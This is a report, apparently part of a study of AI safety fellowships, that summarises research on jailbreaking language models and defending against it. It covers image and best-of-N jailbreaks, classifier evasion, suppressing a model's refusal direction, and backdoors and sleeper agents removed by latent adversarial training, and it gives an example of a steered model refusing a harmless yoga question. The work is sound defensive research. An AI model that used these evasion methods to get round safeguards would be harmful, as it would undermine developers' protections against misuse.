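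Developers can use what fellows produce despite the limits on fellows' access. The rapid-response method that became part of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards came from one of its fellows. A mentor inside a company can take a promising result to colleagues who have the access the fellow lacks. Fellows with mentors elsewhere don't have this direct route, so it may make more sense for them to publish evidence of a weakness than to design a fix that only the developer could install.

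### The extension phase

Ten weeks is rarely enough to write a paper. MATS's ten-week winter 2023–24 program ended on March 15, 2024, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was May 22. A fellow who wanted to submit there had almost ten more weeks to finish the experiments and write them up.

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to its extension phase, which ran from April 1 to July 25. It based its decisions on mentors' endorsements, research plans and independent funding. The funding usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, so these grantmakers had some say in which projects continued. The Long-Term Future Fund gave grants to 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it.

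About 75 percent of the extension fellows published their results in some form, including papers, blog posts and code. MATS reported inconsistent figures for how many had a peer-reviewed paper about five months after the extension ended. In its detailed findings, the share is about 57 percent of the whole cohort, or roughly 21 people. In its summary, it is 57 percent of only those who had published something, which would be about 15 people.

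Almost all of the fellows said they continued because they felt they had only started to build momentum during the main program and were far from having results strong enough to publish. Many said the extension is often the only part of MATS in which they produce work that outsiders can judge. Sara Price, one of the fellows, thought it might be the most valuable part because it gave her more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. The extension also had fewer events and other commitments, which left more time for experiments and writing.

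The extra months may not have caused the publications, because MATS had already selected the fellows whose mentors and plans looked most promising. MATS also gave no publication rate for those who left after ten weeks. It relied heavily on two surveys, with 16 and 18 respondents, so a single person could move a result by about six percentage points. Equal shares of the fellows felt that they had fallen short of their original goals, met them or exceeded them.

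The extension has since become the larger part of the program. MATS said in January 2026 that about 75 percent of fellows continue into it and that it makes up around 60 percent of the time fellows spend in MATS. Those figures fit a main program of 12 weeks and an extension of at least six months. MATS now decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work from the main program.

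Between its six-month pilot and its current four-month cohorts, Anthropic tried a shorter first stage. It offered the October 2025 cohort about two months, with a possible four-month extension if the collaboration was going well. Extension decisions were due in mid-December, and this early deadline may have made a quick test of an existing model more attractive to fellows than a new defense that might not work for months.

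Fellows see less of their mentors during the extension, and some advised later fellows to agree in advance on how much help to expect. Research managers took on a larger role in 2024, and MATS reported that fellows found them more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved. But the managers didn't have all of the mentors' subject knowledge. In one case, new fellows extended a former fellow's project without knowing about the earlier work, and an introduction might have saved them several weeks.

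Fellows have more independence during the extension, but they apply for it mainly to finish what they have started, and they need an endorsement from the mentor who helped choose the subject. A fellow who extends for a full year could spend about 15 months on a line of research that began with a conversation in the first two weeks.

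## What fellows studied under Anthropic's mentors

In its 2024 fellowship announcement, Anthropic put an asterisk beside the earlier projects that its researchers had done with outsiders. Twelve titles have an asterisk, and Anthropic grouped four of them with its robustness research:

- *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*
- *Many-shot jailbreaking*, about attacks that exploit the length of the inputs newer models accept
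- *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, about a way of training models to resist attack
- *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, about using a model that its operators don't trust

An asterisk doesn't show which program, if any, brought the outsiders to Anthropic. They might have come from MATS, from the Astra Fellowship or directly from a university, and only the papers can show which.

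Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on robustness and other subjects, contributed to much of this research. Between July and December 2024, he and his outside collaborators released four studies of jailbreaks, including the first on the list above. Some collaborators worked on several projects. Rajashree Agrawal and Rylan Schaeffer, for example, helped write *Many-shot jailbreaking*, the image study and a study of defending against jailbreaks in a narrow domain.

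### Do image jailbreaks work on more than one model?

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and replies in text. By 2024, researchers knew that if they had such a model's weights, they could use a computer search to find an image that jailbreaks it. They also knew that text jailbreaks found on open models often worked on commercial chatbots. If images transferred in the same way, an attacker could find one on an open model and use it against a closed one.

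In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether an image that jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks others. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built themselves. They optimized an image against one model, then gave it to the others. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

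The image always jailbroke the model the team had optimized it against, and it was universal for that model. But it had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared the same vision component or underlying language model. Safety training made no difference either. When the team optimized single images against eight models at once, each image jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

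Schaeffer's team next looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. When two models started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for one raised the other's score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The score on the model it was made for was about 87.5 percent. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. The researchers got strong transfer only by attacking several near-copies of the target, which an outside attacker usually doesn't have.

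They suggested that images may give the search too much freedom. An attack string of 20 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 256^(512 × 512 × 3), or roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight, rather than anything that models have in common.

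The researchers wrote that they weren't ruling out transferable image jailbreaks and that they lacked the resources to try more sophisticated attacks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), by a different team with Australian and Chinese public funding, later reported image jailbreaks that are universal and transferable. That team blamed earlier failures on images that fitted the attacked model too closely, and it got better transfer partly by restricting the search. Schaeffer's team had suspected this. The 2024 result is therefore best read as evidence about one family of attacks.

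This work came out of the Astra fellowship. The researchers thank Constellation for running it and say that Anthropic funded two of them, Dan Valentine and James Chua. They don't mention MATS. Perez and Schaeffer were the corresponding authors.

### Counting attempts at a larger scale

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studies how attack success grows with the number of attempts on models that take text, images or audio. The researchers fitted power laws to their results to forecast the success rate for more attempts than they had made.

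Forecasting is hard because the chance of success after n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and p varies widely between requests. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time on half of the requests and 0.1 percent of the time on the other half. The average is about 5 percent, which would predict success on 99 percent of requests after 100 attempts. The true figure is 55 percent, because 100 attempts succeed on only about 10 percent of the harder requests. A forecast from the average alone would make a safeguard look much worse than it is at 100 attempts, and would miss the slow further gains a patient attacker could make.

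John Hughes, from the speech-technology company Speechmatics, wrote the initial proposal and led the study with two others. Perez advised them during the first half, and Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic researcher, was the main supervisor during the second. Anthropic funded all three leaders and provided computing credits. The acknowledgements don't name a fellowship, so they don't show whether the study was part of one.

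### A defense that has only one thing to forbid

Developers want their models to refuse many kinds of requests, but it's hard to do this without making the models less useful. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether the problem becomes easier when a model only has to refuse one kind of request, which in their study was help with making a bomb.

They formally define the problem as turning a model M into a defended model with two properties. First, an attacker who spends a reasonable amount, which they set at $2,000 of queries, can't get it to supply technical detail about bombs that the attacker didn't already have. Second, it is at least as capable as M at everything else. Without the second condition, a model that never answered anyone would qualify. The attacker could read the instructions given to the model and its classifiers and query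 the probabilities they assigned to words, but couldn't see their weights. This is more access than the public normally has, so a defense that held up here would probably hold up in a product.

People judged whether each attack had worked, counting a reply as a success only if it went well beyond an encyclopedia entry and gave enough detail to build a lethal device. The researchers avoided an automated judge because a defender could use the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score without solving the underlying problem. Human judging is expensive, and here the researchers did it themselves.

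They tested 16 defenses against up to five kinds of attack:

- seven commercial models with ordinary safety training
- three versions of a model that they trained further to refuse known jailbreaks
- five existing classifiers
- a new classifier of their own, which reads the whole exchange, works through a checklist and blocks the reply if any item is flagged

Every defense failed at least once. Further training helped against attacks similar to those in the training data, but all three versions failed against a different kind. One existing classifier, built on GPT-4o, held up against three kinds of attack but failed completely against a fourth.

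The new classifier did best overall. In a public challenge, participants found six ways past it in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve its instructions. But it missed one of 321 jailbreaks already in circulation, an attack success rate of 0.3 percent. The researchers instead scored classifiers by the share of harmless requests they would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak, and counted a defense as broken above 5 percent. Their classifier gave yes-or-no answers and had no threshold to adjust, so it could catch the last jailbreak only by refusing everything, which gave it a score of 100 percent. On the other four kinds of attack, it scored 0.12 percent.

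The strict measure makes sense if an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. It is less useful for judging a jailbreak that the defender could notice and block the next day. Two existing families of classifiers caught all 321 known jailbreaks, which suggests that training the new classifier on examples, instead of relying on hand-written instructions, would have closed this gap.

Wang and colleagues say the Astra Fellowship made the work possible. Tony Wang, a researcher at MIT, led the project and set its scope, while Perez led its initial direction and advised on experiments. The starting question therefore came at least partly from the mentor, whereas Hughes supplied it in the study of repeated attempts.

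### Rapid response: repairing a safeguard after it fails

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied whether a developer could accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block the whole class after seeing just a few examples. They chose this approach because attempts to build an unbreakable defense had failed. Attackers had beaten some new defenses for language models within hours of release, and a decade of research on defending image classifiers had made little progress.

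To measure this, they built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench from six published attack strategies, each in two forms. The defender has seen examples of the familiar form. The unfamiliar form is a variation that an attacker might try after noticing that the original no longer works. The team ran each form on 100 harmful requests from an existing collection, using different requests for the examples and the tests. A separate language model judged whether each attack had worked. The benchmark also measures how often the repaired system refuses ordinary questions, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack.

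The setup assumes that the developer can recognize a harmful reply after sending it but can't check every reply in time to stop it. This is realistic if checking is slow or expensive, or if the product shows users each reply as the model generates it.

All five repair methods depend on *jailbreak proliferation*, in which a language model reads an observed jailbreak and writes many others in the same style for different harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. This gives the defender plenty of material to learn from, even from a single real example. The team tested the methods on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, an openly available classifier that screens inputs.

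| Method | What the defender does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the input classifier further on the examples and their variants | Largest fall in attack success on both forms, with few extra refusals |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that filter out matching inputs | More than a 15-fold fall on familiar attacks after one example, but much weaker on unfamiliar ones |
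| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of the inputs | Lost much of its effect on unfamiliar attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks each time | Lost less of its effect on unfamiliar attacks than regex or embedding |
| Defense prompt | Adds text to each user's prompt to neutralize the attack | Sometimes did better on unfamiliar attacks, but gained little from more variants |

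With one observed example of each strategy, fine-tuning the classifier cut the average attack success rate by 99.6 percent on familiar attacks and 93.6 percent on unfamiliar ones. These reductions are relative to the starting rate, so the share of attacks that still succeed depends on that rate. If half of the unfamiliar attacks worked before fine-tuning, 3.2 percent would work afterward. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would still have about an 80 percent chance of at least one success, so the approach also needs someone to notice the attempts.

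Most of the gain came from generating variants. When the team trained the classifier on the single observed example, repeated many times, 12 percent of all test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3 percent when it trained on the full set of variants. The capability of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the success rate for the best method by about 40 percent, though not steadily, and hardly helped the other methods. A developer would do better to spend its computing budget on more variants before paying for a better model to write them.

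The team acknowledged that rapid response fails if nobody notices the jailbreak or if the developer takes too long to update the system. It also isn't enough when a single harmful reply can do great damage. It suits threats that require a long series of answers, since the developer then has time to step in. Attackers who know how the updates work may also design jailbreaks that exploit them, and the team called for more research on this.

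The benchmark has weaknesses. The researchers chose the variations that serve as unfamiliar attacks, and a real attacker might go further from the original. The judge was a language model, which avoids the cost of human grading but is open to Wang and colleagues' objection to automated judges. The harmless questions used for training and testing came from the same collection, and the researchers thought the low refusal rate was partly due to the classifier getting used to that collection.

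### From the paper to Anthropic's safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. It couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established this.

The main barrier is a set of classifiers that read inputs and outputs while the model is answering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, introduced the method. Its authors include Perez and Alwin Peng, the lead author of the rapid-response paper. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that describes prohibited, borderline and permitted uses, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. The deployed version at first covered only biological weapons.

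Anthropic plans to use rapid response when someone gets past this barrier. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng's paper and describes the same procedure of generating many jailbreaks similar to the one discovered, then training a classifier to block them. The company aims to do this within days to weeks, depending on the severity. Its own standard requires quick repair, and it calls the research an important part of why it considers this feasible. The public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the same plan.

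Anthropic's documents give some support for its later claim that rapid response was a key component of these safeguards. The standard has seven criteria, and rapid response is the only measure Anthropic lists under one of them, rapid remediation. The method is therefore essential to Anthropic's argument that it meets the standard. But the classifiers do the everyday blocking, and a bug bounty, offline monitoring and threat-intelligence contractors help find the jailbreaks that need a response.

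Outsiders can check that Anthropic cites the paper, and they can rerun the benchmark because the code is public. But Peng's team tested the method with Meta's classifier in front of other companies' models, so the paper doesn't show how well it works inside Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check how many jailbreaks Anthropic has repaired this way, or how quickly. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjustments to the classifiers can often be made in 1 to 10 days, while attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to address. The public version is redacted, and Anthropic wrote both the standard and the assessment of whether it had met it. The claim that a fellow's project became part of a real safeguard is well supported, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how much protection it adds.

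### How the classifiers have fared

Anthropic's early tests were encouraging. In the first, 405 invited red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours, by the company's estimate, attacking a model guarded by prototype classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, grading answers against a list of details that a useful reply would contain. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

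These results don't apply directly to the product. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the tests and that it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past. Also, the challenge was about chemical weapons, while the first deployed classifiers were for biological ones. Skilled attackers now have a reason to report what they find, because the bug bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for 50 hours of work.

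*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026), which introduced the next generation of classifiers in January 2026, credits Peng with substantial help on its two-stage system and on classifiers that judge an exchange as a whole. Wang's team had also built a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, and three of its members, Perez, Sharma and Jesse Mu, later worked on Anthropic's first classifiers. But Meta's Llama Guard already worked that way, so the similarity doesn't show that the idea came from the Astra project.

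Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI for red teaming various versions of the new system. This outside testing makes the evidence less dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

A few months later, Anthropic's own researchers tested 28 jailbreaks against the deployed classifiers on 25 harmful biology requests (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). Most got almost nothing through, but the strongest, an automated attack, evaded the classifiers on 92 to 100 percent of the requests, depending on the model. The test covered the classifiers as they stood, so it doesn't show whether a quick repair, the aim of rapid response, would have stopped the attack.

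The same study weakened another of Anthropic's reassurances, a 2025 argument that even a successful jailbreak often makes a model less capable, so an attacker gets worse help. Zhu's team found that this depends on the model. Jailbreaks lowered the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on biology tests by an average of 33.1 percent, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning effort. The strongest attack lowered Opus 4.6's performance by about 2 percent. The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and all the models were Anthropic's. Even so, the researchers recommended that developers stop relying on this loss of ability when they argue that a frontier model is safe.

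### Whose fellow was Alwin Peng?

MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program both appear to claim the rapid-response work. MATS's page for the paper by Peng and colleagues names Peng as the MATS fellow. Anthropic, describing the work of its own program's participants, credits the method to an unnamed "Anthropic fellow". Peng's team released the paper in November 2024, before the first Anthropic Fellows cohort started in March 2025.

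According to a footnote beside Peng's name in the paper, the work started during MATS. The acknowledgements list MATS, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as Peng's funders, and by the time the paper came out, Peng also listed Anthropic as an affiliation. So Peng began the project as a MATS fellow and then continued it with Anthropic's funding and mentors.

Anthropic probably meant Peng, rather than someone else such as a 2025 fellow who adapted the method for its product. Anthropic's description of the method closely matches the abstract of Peng's paper, and its ASL-3 report from May 2025 cites the paper as the basis for its rapid response. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic used "fellow" loosely, for someone it had funded and supervised before it had a formal program.

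Rapid response is probably the clearest case of a newcomer's robustness project ending up in a product. Although Anthropic supervised and partly funded it, it was a MATS project, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic's formal fellowship achieves. Anyone who adds up the successes listed on the two programs' web pages would count it twice.

The other 2024 projects have similarly mixed origins.

| Study | Program named in the paper | Anthropic's part |
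|---|---|---|
| Image jailbreaks, Schaeffer and colleagues | Astra | Funded two researchers; Perez was a corresponding author |
| Narrow-domain defense, Wang and colleagues | Astra | Supported Hughes; Perez led the initial direction |
| Rapid response, Peng and colleagues | MATS | Funded Peng in part; Perez and Sharma were co-authors |
| Repeated attempts, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* | None in the acknowledgements | Funded the three leaders; Perez advised, then Sharma supervised |

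Perez contributed to all four papers, while the programs varied. For a newcomer in 2024, working with Perez's group seems to have influenced the choice of subject more than the program did. But these papers were chosen because they are about jailbreaks. Perez's outside collaborators also worked on AI debate and on whether models give honest accounts of their reasoning, so joining his group didn't commit anyone to robustness.

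### After the formal program began

MATS now lists robustness as one of five research areas in Anthropic's stream, with classifiers and the work on repeated attempts as examples. Five of the 11 mentors it lists are interested in adversarial robustness and safeguards: Perez, Joe Benton, Stephen McAleer, Nicholas Carlini and Sara Price. All five also list other interests, so a fellow matched with one of them might spend the program on something else.

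MATS also describes a larger "megastream", in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects at the start. A jailbreak project there competes with many more proposals than it would in a stream devoted to robustness.

Robustness work has continued among Anthropic's own fellows. *Value Probes* (2026), released in October, is about automated red teaming, in which a trained predictor guides the search for inputs that make a model fail. One of its authors thanks the Anthropic Fellows Program for its support, Constellation for office space, and Perez for first bringing the group of fellows together. In the narrow-domain study, by contrast, the contribution statement credits Perez with the initial direction of the research.

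## What fellows studied under interpretability, university and government mentors

Ethan Perez's collaborators mostly studied jailbreaks without examining the model's internals, as in the rapid-response project. Fellows with interpretability mentors studied how models represent refusal internally. Fellows with a university mentor studied whether training could remove harmful behavior that ordinary training only hides. Mentors at a government institute offered fellows the chance to test other people's safeguards.

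### How a model represents refusal

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many suspect that a model represents a concept, such as humor or truth, as a direction in that space, and that the concept is more strongly present the farther the point lies along that direction.

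Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of 13 openly available chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each one, the team found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Preventing a model from representing this direction largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening the direction made it refuse harmless ones. One model with the direction strengthened, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't help because yoga might be dangerous.

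The team checked whether each reply contained a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and used Llama Guard 2, the classifier that Peng's team also used, to judge whether the reply was harmful. A phrase check alone would count nonsense as compliance.

Refusal also turned out to be fairly separate from the models' other abilities. Interfering with it changed the scores of the largest model in each family by at most 1.5 points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but lowered them by 1.0 to 3.5 points on a test of truthfulness. The researchers thought this drop made sense because the truthfulness test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

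With its refusal direction suppressed, the largest Llama 2 model gave forbidden content in response to 62.9 percent of a standard set of harmful requests when it ran without its default instructions, but only 4.4 percent when it ran with them. The instructions made little difference to the Qwen models. This suggests that something besides the single direction supports refusal in Llama 2. The team's further analysis indicated that the wording of the instructions didn't fully explain the gap.

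The researchers also used the direction to study how a jailbreak works. They gave one small model 128 harmful requests on their own, with a string of text that jailbroke the model, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction was strong when the requests appeared alone or with the random string, but with the jailbreak string it fell to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but drew on the jailbreak string instead when it was present. Because the researchers tested only one model and one string, the result doesn't explain jailbreaks in general.

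Nina Panickssery first proposed looking for a refusal direction, and she mentored Arditi and Obeso when they began this project in SPAR. Arditi and another co-author, Aaquib Syed, continued it in MATS under Neel Nanda, who became the main supervisor. Arditi led the research and made the central discovery. Panickssery worked at Anthropic, as Perez did, but she proposed a project about a model's internals, so her specialty seems to have shaped the question more than her employer did.

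### What later research changed

Arditi's team described its result as an existence proof, meaning that it had shown that such a direction exists, but not that theirs was the best or only one. The team also acknowledged that it didn't know what the direction represented, which might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or something people have no word for. Later researchers have revised the finding on both points.

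*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, tested whether there is only one direction. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …, bₖ such that any mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0,

also controls refusal. All the mixtures together form a cone. When k is 1, the cone is a single direction, as in Arditi's account. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so it's misleading to speak of *the* refusal direction. The earlier experiments still stand, because one direction can be enough to control refusal even if others would do as well. But a developer who protected or monitored only one of them might leave the rest exposed.

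*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the different reasons models refuse, such as a request being unsafe, beyond the model's ability or too vague. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differed, although those for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Pushing a model along any of the directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more of what it should refuse and also more of what it shouldn't. The researchers traced this to a core of components that all the categories share, plus some that belong to one category and affect the style of the refusal. A single control over how much a model refuses therefore remains a good approximation, even though the model represents refusal in more detail internally.

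*Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful. This may resolve a conflict that Arditi's team noticed between their results and Andy Zou's work on representation engineering. Zou's work found that jailbreak strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi's team saw the refusal direction collapse. Both results can be right if the two groups were measuring different things. If so, a monitor that reads a model's representation of harmfulness might catch some jailbreaks that the model fails to refuse.

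### Training against disturbances inside the model

Research with Jeffrey Ladish on open models had already found that retraining a model can undo its safety training. Other researchers had likened such training to a wrapper around abilities that stay much the same. Stephen Casper, who mentored in the same MATS cohort as Ladish, wanted a method that changed models more deeply.

The usual remedy for jailbreaks is *adversarial training*. Developers search for inputs that make a model fail, train it to behave properly on them, and repeat. This only fixes the kinds of failure they find. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs the model's activations partway through its processing and trains it to behave properly anyway, without a search for inputs. The idea had circulated in AI safety since at least 2019, when Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger wrote about it, and researchers had used versions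 of it on image classifiers.

To write down the objective, split the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns a text x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into a reply. Let y be the desired reply, let L measure how far the model is from giving it, and let θ stand for all the model's parameters. The disturbance δ is a list of numbers added to the activations. Training then solves

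min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ], where the size of δᵢ is at most ε.

The training procedure finds the disturbance that most damages the reply for each example i (the part in brackets), then adjusts the parameters so that the reply is right despite the disturbance. The limit ε matters because an unlimited disturbance could scramble the activations completely, and no training would help. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula, except that δᵢ is added to the input xᵢ, inside f.

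The disturbances stand in for jailbreaks and other surprises that will arrive as ordinary inputs, rather than for an attacker who can access the model's internals. They cover failures that nobody has found yet, but they can also produce activations that no real text would cause, so the model also trains against failures that could never happen.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on three tasks. They planted *backdoors* in each model, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, and then compared ways of retraining it without using the triggers. The results varied a good deal:

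- On image classification, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and resistance to attack. The gain from latent adversarial training was 68 percent larger than the gain from ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a patch on the image. It was only 1.5 percent larger for backdoors triggered by natural features of an image.
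- On a classifier that detects descriptions of people getting hurt, the gains were about 1 percent larger.
- On text generation, latent adversarial training removed backdoors better with one dataset, and ordinary adversarial training did so with another, although the backdoors were the same.

In some settings, every method the team tried entrenched a backdoor further. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the team didn't test jailbreaks.

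That first paper lists university affiliations and no fellowship, so it isn't program work. But Casper and his coauthors suggested aiming the disturbances at a specific harmful reply next, perhaps as a defense against jailbreaks. MATS fellows took this up in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Five of its six core contributors listed MATS, and the sixth listed Astra. Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT supervised, and Perez was among the advisers. In the first paper, Casper and his coauthors had thanked five of the six for conversations and feedback, so those five may have helped shape the suggestion they later followed.

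In the fellows' version, called *targeted* latent adversarial training, the disturbance δᵢ has a different aim. Instead of making the desired reply as unlikely as possible, it makes a particular harmful reply ỹᵢ as likely as possible:

min over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), ỹᵢ ).

The model then learns to give the desired reply yᵢ under that disturbance. If a user asks how to build a bomb, ỹᵢ would be the instructions and yᵢ would be a refusal. The fellows disturbed four layers spread evenly through the model, which usually worked better than disturbing one.

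### What the fellows' version achieved

The fellows tried the method on jailbreaks, backdoors and dangerous knowledge. For jailbreaks, they attacked the trained models with plain harmful requests and five published methods. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its averages cover the five published methods.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average attack success rate | Success rate of the best attack | Score on a general knowledge test |
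|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 21.8% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| With refusal training | 7.2% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With refusal training and latent adversarial training | 2.2% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone raised the success rate of one attack from 8.9 to 14.3 percent, so training a model to refuse more doesn't protect it equally against all attacks. The version in the last row lowered that attack's success rate to 3.3 percent. It lost 2.5 points on the knowledge test but still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests.

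The model in the last row also went through adversarial training on the numerical form of its input, so some of the improvement in the table may not come from latent adversarial training. The fellows tested this added training separately on Llama 2, where the full combination was the most robust on average, but they didn't report a separate test for Llama 3. The results may also understate robustness because the fellows used an automated judge called StrongReject. When they checked its verdicts by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful might have failed. Wang's team had avoided automated judges for other reasons, but both studies show how much an attack success rate depends on who does the grading. The fellows also found ways to jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, though they described this as relatively difficult.

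The method probably suited a fellowship because it needed little compute. Each training run took less than 12 hours on a single graphics processor. R2D2, an earlier defense that trains a model against attack strings it must search for, needed eight processors. On Llama 2, the fellows' method did as well or better on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model.

The fellows tested backdoor removal on five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger that turned off harmless behavior. They assumed that a developer would know roughly what the bad behavior looked like but not what triggered it. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favor good replies over bad ones, helped little and made one backdoor worse. Adding latent adversarial training worked on all five models. In one, the average safety score with the trigger present rose from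 −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary training alone and to 2.7 with latent adversarial training added.

The evidence does not fully support the fellows' suggestion that they had a solution to the problem of "sleeper agents", a term from a study led by Hubinger in which adversarial training sometimes strengthened a backdoor. The five backdoors all led to the same broad kind of harm, which the fellows had examples of, and in Casper's first study the untargeted method had strengthened backdoors under some settings.

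The tests on dangerous knowledge were less encouraging. The fellows started with existing methods for making a model forget facts about biology and hacking, and added latent adversarial training to each. The models forgot more, and with the better method their scores on general tests fell by only one or two points. But very little further training brought much of the knowledge back, so the models hadn't really forgotten it. On average, the retraining closed 74.7 percent of the gap between the altered model and the original without latent adversarial training, and 59.9 percent with it. The fellows acknowledged that there was much room for improvement, and that their results supported but didn't confirm the idea that the method removes the mechanisms behind harmful behavior.

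### Does the training change how refusal is represented?

Work outside the fellowships combined the two lines of research. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, one with its original safety training, one with adversarial training on its input, and one with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over many and so make it harder to attack. The two most important directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation between that model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54 percent in the original model and 49 percent in the model with adversarial training on its input.

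The team then attacked each model's refusal direction, which they computed from that model's own activations. After the attack, the model with adversarial training on its input refused 38.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20.4 percent for the original model and 16.9 percent for the model with latent adversarial training. The researchers concluded that latent adversarial training left the model more exposed to this attack than the original. But with 520 requests, the margins of error for the original and the latent-trained model overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The advantage of adversarial training on the input is much clearer.

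These results don't refute the fellows' work, because Abbas and colleagues used Casper's untargeted method, not the targeted one, and tested it against an attacker with access to the model's internals, which Casper's team had explicitly excluded. The results do matter to a developer who plans to release a model's weights, since that kind of attacker then becomes realistic. Abbas and colleagues also tested only one small model from 2023, and the fellows tested none larger than 8 billion parameters, so neither group could tell how latent adversarial training affects a frontier model.

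*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, describes latent adversarial training as a more general method for adversarial robustness and credits Casper's first paper. That passage doesn't say that the company uses the method. The paper also warns that full resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible.

### What government and security mentors offered

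According to MATS, the UK AI Security Institute's red-team stream covers misuse (securing models against bad actors), alignment (whether models behave as intended) and control (keeping a model in check even if it doesn't behave as intended). Only the misuse work is about jailbreaks in the usual sense.

For misuse, the team has suggested building test environments for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A safeguard designed for chat may not be enough for an agent, because a series of actions can cause harm even if each one looks innocent.

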